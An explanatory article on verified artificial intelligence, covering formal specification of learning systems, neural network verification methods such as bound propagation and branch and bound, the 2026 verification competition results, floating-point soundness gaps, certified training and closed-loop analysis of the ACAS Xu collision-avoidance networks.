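# Verified artificial intelligence and the place of shielding within it

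## What does verified AI aim to establish?

Verified artificial intelligence is a research programme in computer science that aims to provide strong assurances, ideally proofs, that AI systems meet mathematically stated requirements. These systems contain learned components, today usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The programme belongs to formal methods, the field that specifies, designs and checks systems with mathematical rigour. Chip designers use formal methods routinely, and software engineers use them to find bugs and security holes, but these methods are much harder to apply to a car that recognises pedestrians from camera images.

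The question that formal verification answers is short. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$ that the system should have. A verifier then has to decide whether

$$S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

which reads: the system, running together with the environment, satisfies the property. The two run in a closed loop, so that each affects the other's next step. $\Phi$ is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. $E$ has to describe everything outside the system that the answer depends on, including other drivers and the weather.

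### What a yes and a no are worth

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use an automated emergency braking system as their running example. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which detects and classifies objects ahead, and a controller brakes when the car gets too close to one. The car must keep a minimum distance $d_{\min}$ from every other agent or object on the road. If $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest one at time $t$, then $\Phi$ is the condition that $d_t \geq d_{\min}$ at every $t$.

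For example, suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, the network detects the obstacle at 40 metres, the brakes act half a second later, and they slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. Let $d_{\min}$ be 2 metres. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and another $20^2/(2 \cdot 8) = 25$ metres while braking, so it stops 5 metres from the obstacle and $\Phi$ holds. This calculation tests only one case. A verifier has to establish that $\Phi$ holds for every speed, road and obstacle that $E$ allows. There may be infinitely many such cases, and a proof can cover them all, which no amount of test driving can do.

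Now let $E$ include wet roads, on which the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The braking distance doubles to 50 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 13 metres per second. The verifier returns "no", normally with a counterexample (also called an error trace), which is a concrete run that ends in the violation. Engineers can replay the run and repair the design.

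When the verifier answers yes, it sometimes also produces a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. The proof applies only to the system $S$, environment $E$ and specification $\Phi$ as they were written down. If $E$ contains only dry roads, the proof remains valid even if the car slides into the obstacle in the rain. A proof about distance also doesn't rule out the car running a red light, unless $\Phi$ covers red lights. A no can mislead as well, because the counterexample may rely on something that is possible in $E$ but not in the real world.

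### How a verifier reaches its answer

In model checking, an algorithm explores every state that a model can reach and checks the property as it goes. It needs little human help, but the number of states tends to grow much faster than the model. In theorem proving, a person and a program build a proof step by step from axioms, and the program checks each step. This method can handle infinite models but takes a great deal of expert labour. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving works on logical formulas about numbers and other data. The solver either finds values that make a formula true or establishes that none exist.

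To verify something with an SMT solver, one asks it for a violation. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a tiny example. Take the function $f(x) = x$, allow inputs within 0.1 of 1, and claim that the output $r$ is always at least 1. The solver receives the conditions under which the claim would fail:

$$|x - 1| \leq 0.1, \quad r = x, \quad r < 1$$

It can return $x = 0.99$, which is a counterexample. If the conditions had no solution, the claim would be true for every allowed input, and there would be no need to try them one by one.

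The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, shows how far such methods can go with conventional software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an agenda for research on AI safety, cites it as a complete, general-purpose kernel that has been mathematically checked against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

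A verifier's soundness determines whether its answer can be trusted, and its completeness determines whether the answer is useful. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2019) considers solvers that can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A solver is sound if the property holds whenever the solver returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a property that holds. A solver that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. All the methods in the survey are sound, but some are incomplete because they approximate, for example by computing a set of possible outputs that is larger than the true set. If the larger set contains no forbidden outputs, neither does the true set, but if it contains some, the true set may or may not.

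Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and as complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A tool that reports a violation where there is none is therefore unsound under this definition but only incomplete under Liu and colleagues' definition. Both definitions of soundness concern the model given to the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that soundness for a mathematical model of a network may not carry over to the deployed network, where numerical precision affects the results.

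### Systems that learn

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network is a well-defined mathematical object, but it has no line of code that corresponds to a concept such as "pedestrian" and no programmer's reasoning for a verifier to check.

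In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error rather than from examples. It takes an action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and over many attempts the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone. When the drone steers north in a south-westerly wind, it reaches the cell to the north with probability $p$ and drifts into the cell to the north-east, which may contain a building, with probability $1 - p$. Once the policy is fixed, the drone's path depends only on chance, and one can calculate how likely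 it is to hit something.

Learning of this kind does not guarantee safety. The agent has to try actions to discover their consequences, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent acting on the best of its current knowledge may choose something unsafe. They discuss shields, components that block an agent's unsafe actions while it runs, as one approach within verified AI.

"Safe" also has a narrower technical sense in this field. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "The car never comes within 2 metres of an obstacle" is a safety property, and any violation can be observed at a definite moment. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which no finite observation can refute because the car might still arrive later. Deadlines change the classification. Könighofer and colleagues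 count "reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because after 30 minutes it is clear whether the car has met the requirement. A car that never moves satisfies many safety properties, so a proof of safety alone does not show that a system is useful.

### From "provably correct" to "ideally provable"

The programme's founding document was a workshop paper. In June 2016 Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a public workshop on safety and control for AI. The announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported that many technical leaders believed the main limit on the use of AI was confidence in its safety. Its example was an autonomous car driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The university also planned a technical meeting and an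 open call for white papers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the technical meeting on 27 June and the public one on 28 June, with sessions including one on mathematical models and reasoning.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, then at the University of California, Berkeley, answered the call with a white paper in July 2016. They revised it in October 2017 and July 2020. In 2022, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, published a reworked version.

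In the first abstract, verified AI meant designing AI-based systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematically specified requirements. In the 2020 version, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry instead describe systems that have "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" with respect to such requirements. In a footnote, they attribute the revision to the evolution of their views but do not discuss this phrase.

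It is still a substantial concession. A system either has a proof of correctness or lacks one, whereas assurance comes in degrees, and "ideally" makes proof the best case rather than a requirement. Under the later wording, a braking system could count as a success for verified AI without a proof of $\Phi$, provided that the evidence for $\Phi$ is strong. Someone must still state $\Phi$ mathematically and weigh the evidence against it, so a car that has merely driven many uneventful miles doesn't qualify.

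The concession is consistent with Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's broad definition of formal methods, which includes any technique that uses some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis. They give simulation-based hardware verification and model-based testing as examples. So they count a best-effort search for violations as formal verification if a formal requirement guides it. Such a search is usually called falsification. For the braking system, a falsifier could run a simulator, record the smallest value of $d_t - d_{\min}$ in each run, and use an optimisation algorithm to adjust speeds, weather and obstacles to make that value negative. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample, at least in the simulator. If it fails, $\Phi$ may be true or the search may have missed a violation. "Formal verification" in this literature can therefore refer to a proof or to a search that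 found no violation, and readers should check which was done.

### Five challenges

In slides from 2021, Seshia divides formal methods into specification (what the system must or must not do), verification (why it does or doesn't meet the specification) and synthesis (how to build it so that it does). The white paper's five challenges span all three. Three concern writing down $E$, $\Phi$ and $S$. Of the other two, one concerns the computation that checks whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$, and the other concerns designing systems that satisfy $\Phi$ from the start.

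**Environment modelling.** Verification requires a model of the environment, but engineers often use machine learning because the environment is too complicated to describe. For a self-driving car, even the number of nearby road users is unknown in advance, let alone their intentions. The traditional remedy is to over-approximate by letting $E$ include every behaviour that might occur, and probably many that never will. A proof against such an $E$ is sound, but if the surrounding cars may do anything, an accident is always possible and the verifier reports collisions that engineers can't use. Probabilities would help, but they have to be estimated from data. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry insist that the model should include the uncertainty of those estimates, for example by using a set of possible values for each transition probability instead of a single number.

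Their principle for $E$ is to model it in a way that is data-driven, probabilistic and "introspective". In introspective modelling, an algorithm examines the system and works out the weakest assumption about the world under which $\Phi$ would hold, rather than trying to describe the world completely. In the invented example above, the car has 40 metres, needs to keep 2 and uses up 10 before the brakes act, so it must stop within 28. It can do so if the road allows a deceleration of at least $20^2/(2 \cdot 28)$, or about 7.1 metres per second squared. The car could then monitor this one quantity while driving. They report that they had extracted such assumptions only in very simple cases.

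**Formal specification.** Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian mathematically in terms of pixels, so nobody can state formally what it means for the perception network to be correct. Machine learning usually relies on labelled data instead, but labels give the right answer for only finitely many images, and a specification has to cover all of them. A specification is also traditionally either true or false of a given run, whereas learning systems optimise numerical rewards and costs, several of which may conflict.

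The proposal here is to start with a requirement for the whole system and derive from it what the network must deliver. The car's distance requirement is easy to state. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs 37 metres (10 to react, 25 to brake, 2 to spare). The network can therefore miss an obstacle at 60 metres without harm if it finds it at 45, but first finding it at 30 is too late. This gives a partial specification for the network without defining what it is supposed to recognise. To deal with the mismatch of form, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest languages in which a requirement has a numerical value as well as a truth value, so that a run can satisfy it narrowly or comfortably. They also recommend specification mining, which infers formal requirements from data and observed behaviour.

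**Modelling systems that learn.** A conventional program or circuit has an exact description, which the modeller simplifies. A perception network has one too, but the network and its set of possible inputs are so large that modelling them is hard. The networks in the braking example had up to 60 million parameters. A camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, with 256 levels per colour, can have $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values, a number with over four million digits. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a proof about their earlier weights may no longer apply.

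The corresponding principle is to use automatic abstraction (replacing the network with a simpler model that is easier to analyse), explanations that a verifier can use, and "semantic" analysis. Nearly all of those possible images are noise that no camera will ever record, so semantic analysis varies features of a traffic scene, such as the cars' positions and colours and the time of day, and searches that far smaller space for failures. A renderer has to turn each scene into an image for the network, so the result also depends on the quality of the renderer.

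**Computational engines.** Even when $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$ have all been specified, the verification question may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. For example, it is undecidable in general whether a linear hybrid system, a relatively simple model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches, can reach a given state. Researchers can look for classes of problem that are both tractable and realistic, or they can accept methods that are incomplete or unsound.

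The classic way to verify a large system is to split it into components, verify each one against a contract of the form "if the inputs satisfy this, the outputs will satisfy that", and then combine the contracts into a guarantee for the whole. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* expresses some hope for AI systems built this way. But a contract is a specification, and the perception component may not have one. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry therefore propose inferring contracts from an analysis of the whole system. They combine this with quantitative methods, which return a number instead of yes or no, and with randomised methods. One randomised method, control improvisation, generates test or training scenes that must obey hard rules (cars don't overlap), should resemble real traffic, and must be varied enough to satisfy a stated condition on their distribution.

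**Correct-by-construction design** aims to avoid the search for errors by deriving a system from its specification so that the system cannot violate it. Circuit designers can interleave verification with each step of the design. For learned components, the white paper proposes formal inductive synthesis, in which a learner produces a candidate and an oracle checks it and returns counterexamples that the learner uses to improve it. For the braking system, the oracle might be a falsifier that finds scenes in which the network's mistake leads to a collision, and those scenes would go into the next round of training. When the falsifier stops finding collisions, that doesn't prove that none are possible, so the result is only as good as the oracle. A related proposal, safe learning, is to compute an envelope of safe behaviour in advance and let the learning algorithm tune the controller only within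 it. Combining components is also difficult. If one network interprets camera images and another interprets laser measurements, and each meets its specification under certain assumptions, no general theory establishes when the pair is more reliable than either alone.

### Why proof before deployment was not going to be enough

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call correct-by-construction design "perhaps the toughest challenge of all", and they did not expect anyone to meet it in full. Because verification is mostly undecidable and environments are hard to model, they thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to build or verify such systems without restrictive assumptions. The 2017 revision singles out autonomous driving, the programme's main example, as a domain where this applies. This difficulty led them to include run-time assurance in the programme. Designers establish what they can before deployment,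 and add components that monitor the system in operation and step in when the assumptions fail. Their standard example is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, formally verified backup.

The invented car shows how the two halves could fit together. Before deployment, someone proves that $\Phi$ holds at 20 metres per second as long as the road allows a deceleration of 7.2 metres per second squared. In operation, a monitor estimates the grip of the tyres and limits the car to 15 metres per second when the estimate drops to 4. From that speed the car needs about 36 metres to react and stop on the wet road, so it stops about 4 metres before an obstacle detected at 40 metres. This works only if the monitor measures grip correctly before an obstacle appears. In the 2020 version, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry still described it as a largely unsolved problem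 to extract such assumptions, translate them into monitors, and choose what to do when a monitor raises the alarm.

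## What can be proved about a trained neural network on its own?

A trained neural network is a fixed function $f$ from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers, so one can ask a verification question about it without modelling any brakes, roads or drivers. The environment $E$ shrinks to a set $X$ of inputs, and the specification $\Phi$ shrinks to a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is

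$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Usually $X$ is a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and $Y$ consists of a few linear inequalities on the outputs.

### Local robustness and aircraft advisories

The property of this form that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Their interest comes from adversarial examples, inputs with alterations too small for a person to notice that nevertheless make a network misclassify them. Take an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and allow every pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$. The network is locally robust at $x$ if it gives the label $y$ to every image $x'$ that can result:

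$$\max_j |x'_j - x_j| \leq \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')_y > f(x')_i \text{ for every } i \neq y$$

Here $f(x')_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes verification as a minimisation problem, in which the task is to find the smallest lead that the correct class has over any other class anywhere in the box. If that lead is positive, no attack within $\epsilon$ can change the label.

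Local robustness concerns one image at a time, and someone has to supply the correct label. The ACAS Xu networks, a set of 45 that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions, allow more meaningful requirements. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs, one per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write requirements relevant to flight safety. For instance, $X$ could contain every state in which another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, and $Y$ could require that the output for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

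Researchers check ten such properties, four on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, which makes 186 questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original attempts took between seconds and days per question, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property holds for 139 questions, and for the other 47 the tools found an input on which the network violates it.

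### A network small enough to check by hand

The following invented network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is active when its input is positive. We want to prove that $y$ is at most 3.

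Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, pushes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference $x_1 - x_2$. Each hidden unit therefore outputs something between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. That bound is sound, but it exceeds 3, so the method fails to prove the claim. $y$ can never reach 4, because $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. The method doesn't capture this connection because it computes a separate range for each unit.

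Splitting on whether each unit is active restores it. Within each case the network is an ordinary linear function:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ | Limit on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | active | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

These four cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 2 and the claim holds.

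Verifiers try to avoid splitting by computing better bounds first. For $z$ between −2 and 2, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $z/2 + 1$. Putting that line in place of both units gives

$$y \leq \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \leq 3$$

This method, called linear bound propagation, proves the claim without considering separate cases. It succeeds here because it expresses the bound on each unit in terms of the inputs, so the two $x_2$ terms cancel.

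The linear bound of 3 is too loose to prove a tighter claim, that $y$ is at most 2.5, so a verifier has to combine bounding with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The algorithm picks a unit, say $h_1$, and computes new bounds for each half of the split. Where $h_1$ is inactive, $y$ equals $h_2$, which is at most 2, so the claim holds and the algorithm can close that half without splitting on $h_2$. Where $h_1$ is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the algorithm also splits on $h_2$ and gets the limits of 2 in the table. It has examined three cases rather than four. In a large network, most of the savings come from closing branches early.

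An algorithm can also split the input ranges. If the range of $x_2$ is cut at zero, one of the hidden units is at most 1 in each half, and plain intervals give a bound of 3, which is enough to prove the original claim. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits input ranges on small networks and units on larger ReLU networks.

### Why the worst case is hard

Each unit that may be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so $n$ such units allow up to $2^n$ cases. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The tools can still finish because they rarely have to check close to this many. Often the bounds show that a unit is active throughout $X$, or inactive throughout $X$, so it doesn't need to be split into two cases. This happens for more units when $X$ is smaller, which is one reason small values of $\epsilon$ are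 easier.

Exact verification of ReLU networks probably can't be made fast in every case, however. De Palma cites the result that it is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known algorithm solves every instance of these problems in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

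Turning a formula into a network, as one of the competition's benchmarks does, shows the connection. Let inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1 stand for truth values, with 1 for true. Then $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 if the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" is false, and 0 if it is true. The expression $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ is 0 when $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that aren't truth values. If the network has one such unit for each clause and one such expression for each variable, the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes all of them zero. A verifier that always ran quickly could therefore be used to solve satisfiability quickly.

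### What the tools managed in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams for the year before, one of which withdrew. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track had six more benchmarks. Each instance is one network with one property and one time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, such as 20 seconds per instance for one set of sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for the larger image classifiers. The rules allow six hours for a whole benchmark.

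A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The highest possible total in the regular track is 2,400.

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won with 2,344 points. It had also won in 2025. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6, NeuralSAT with 1,725.5 and NNV with 1,149.5. Vibecheck is an odd newcomer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and in the regular track it received no penalty for a wrong answer. (Bak is also one of the competition's organisers,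 and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, so the contestants had some say in the contest.)

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. For comparison, a deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without any branching, managed 544 proofs. SuperSimple had no graphics processor, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it gives an idea of how much branch and bound adds. The winner's results vary a good deal between benchmarks:

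| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
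| Traffic signs | sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT | image classification | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN had no difficulty with the largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, but some of the properties in that benchmark allow only a single pixel to change. The networks in the ViT benchmark are vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the architecture that language models also use. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers would have a chance of verifying them. Besides ReLU, transformers contain several kinds of non-linear operation that are harder to bound. The traffic-sign networks have weights of only +1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

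The CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude instances that simple linear bounds could already prove, so these percentages also aren't success rates for ordinary images. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, by contrast, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances.

### Who checks the verifier?

On ViT, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The result deserves some suspicion. When tools disagree about whether a property holds, the one claiming a proof keeps its points unless someone produces a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed most of the ViT instances with known counterexamples, and it warns in its description that this version may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. This doesn't show that its 200 proofs are wrong, but the competition had little chance of detecting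 errors in them.

Some benchmarks exist to catch such mistakes. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN, whose own team proposed the benchmark, received its only penalty there. NeuralSAT received eight there and 94 across the whole regular track. The organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so these figures don't measure false proofs alone. Agate, which received 955 penalties, had a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

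A more thorough remedy would be for tools to back every proof with a checkable certificate, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that a property holds, users currently have to trust its code.

Rounding complicates even the checking of a counterexample. To allow for it, earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Suppose the claim about the hand-sized network is that its output stays below 2.00005. The claim is true, since the maximum output is 2. But a checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept the input $(1, 0)$, whose output is exactly 2, as a counterexample, and would then count both "the claim holds" and "the claim fails" as correct answers.

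In 2026 the organisers stopped applying any tolerance to the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed reference program and checked whether the output met the condition for a violation. If it met the condition exactly, the counterexample counted in full and could also overturn another tool's proof. If it missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not be used against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference program also rounds its numbers.

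### The network in the proof and the network in the machine

Many verification algorithms reason about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives simple examples of the effects of this rounding. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. One layer of a network may add thousands of products, and two processors or software libraries may add them in different orders. The machine can therefore compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

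Rounding errors rarely matter when a proof has a comfortable margin. In a small network, a true maximum of 2 against a limit of 3 leaves plenty of room for them. They are dangerous when the margin is very small, and an attacker can search for such cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network and a complete verifier and searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted the verifier's robustness results. They also designed networks whose structure and weights cause an incomplete verifier to produce wrong results. This second attack is a minor worry for a company that checks its own network in good faith, but a serious one for anybody who accepts a network and its certificate from a supplier.

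A verifier can fix this by widening its bounds to cover every possible rounding error. PyRAT's developers report that it does this on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim the same for its faster mode on graphics processors. Another option is to verify the code that carries out the network's arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes this approach, evaluating eight general-purpose software verifiers on a benchmark of 912 verification problems written in the programming language C. The benchmark's largest networks have about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGGNet16.

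### Training a network so that proofs become easy

A verifier can fail to prove that a robust network is robust if its bounds are too loose. Certified training addresses this by adjusting the network's weights so that bounds become easy to prove.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad. To train for robustness, one would like to reduce $\mathcal{L}^*$, the largest loss that any permitted alteration of the input can cause. Computing $\mathcal{L}^*$ exactly is as hard as verification, so trainers use a substitute. In adversarial training, they attack the network and use the loss on the worst input they find, which can only underestimate $\mathcal{L}^*$. In certified training, they calculate a loss from the bounds, which can only overestimate it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial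 Distillation*, summarise the relation as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} \leq \mathcal{L}^* \leq \mathcal{L}_{\text{bounds}}$$

In the hand-sized network, interval bounds give an upper limit of 4 on the output, but the true maximum is 2. Training on those bounds penalises the network for the limit of 4, and so favours weights for which the limit is closer to the true maximum.

Networks trained with crude interval bounds consistently outperform those trained with tighter linear bounds, although one would expect tighter bounds to improve training. Both De Palma and Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that the looser bounds vary more smoothly as the weights change, which makes the loss easier to reduce.

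Networks trained only on bounds are easy to verify but less accurate on unaltered images. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate, but De Palma notes that verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time. The best current methods mix the two losses, for example as $(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bounds}}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This mixture may lie below $\mathcal{L}^*$, so a low value during training doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the finished network.

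The 2026 competition included a benchmark built from networks of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues report the networks' accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved robustness within 1,000 seconds. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small images, with 10 and 200 classes respectively. An $\epsilon$ of 2/255 lets every colour value shift by up to two steps out of 255.

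| Images | $\epsilon$ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Going from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowers standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. The resulting network has a guarantee on about a third of the unaltered images but misclassifies more than two in five. It's hard to think of a safety-critical product for which this would be acceptable. The comparison between the first two rows is more encouraging. The wide network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, and the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often. If all the timed-out images were in fact robust, the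 wide network would reach a certified accuracy of 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may therefore be partly due to the verifier's speed rather than the network itself.

Researchers are still reducing the accuracy that networks lose when they are trained to be certifiable. De Palma trains such a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher", and reports significant improvements in the balance between accuracy and certified robustness. Melis and colleagues have the network imitate the teacher's output scores instead, and find that this raises certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over imitating features in the same set-up.

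### What the proof leaves out

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, deliberately write that verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications". The distinction is useful because a proved property can be of little consequence. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the network must recognise indoor objects when the camera moves slightly, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 instances. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera.

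The ACAS Xu properties are much closer to what people care about, but they too concern a single advisory in a single state. Showing that two aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop proof, because their separation depends on how they respond to a whole sequence of advisories.

The choice of $X$ can be just as hard to justify. In safeNLP, researchers take a sentence, generate rewordings that preserve its meaning, and convert each version into a list of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box around these lists and ask whether the network classifies every point in it correctly. If a user types a rewording that falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples in this benchmark may be inputs that no user could produce.

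The gap is wider for images. Proving robustness for 10,000 test images covers only a small box of inputs around each one, and the next photograph from the camera will almost certainly fall outside all of them. An engineer could run the verifier again on the new photograph, but this would at best prove that nearby images receive the same label. If the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow, it may make the same mistake on all of those nearby images. Ruling out such a mistake would require a formal definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has.

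## What can be shown about a whole system that contains a neural network?

The ACAS Xu networks are a standard test for neural network verifiers, which have proved many of their properties. Two aircraft can still nearly collide when one follows the networks' advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed this by analysing the networks in a closed loop with a model of both aircraft. Once a second, a network advises the aircraft to turn or fly straight on, and the aircraft's movement changes the distance and angles in the next input. Even if a verifier proves that the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the turn could be in the wrong direction, or the next advisory could reverse it.

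Bak and Tran assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Their algorithm starts from near collisions, defined as a horizontal separation below 500 feet when vertical separation is lost, and works backwards to check whether an ordinary encounter can lead to one. They round the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replay any failure on the original networks to check that it is real. Finding a real failure usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

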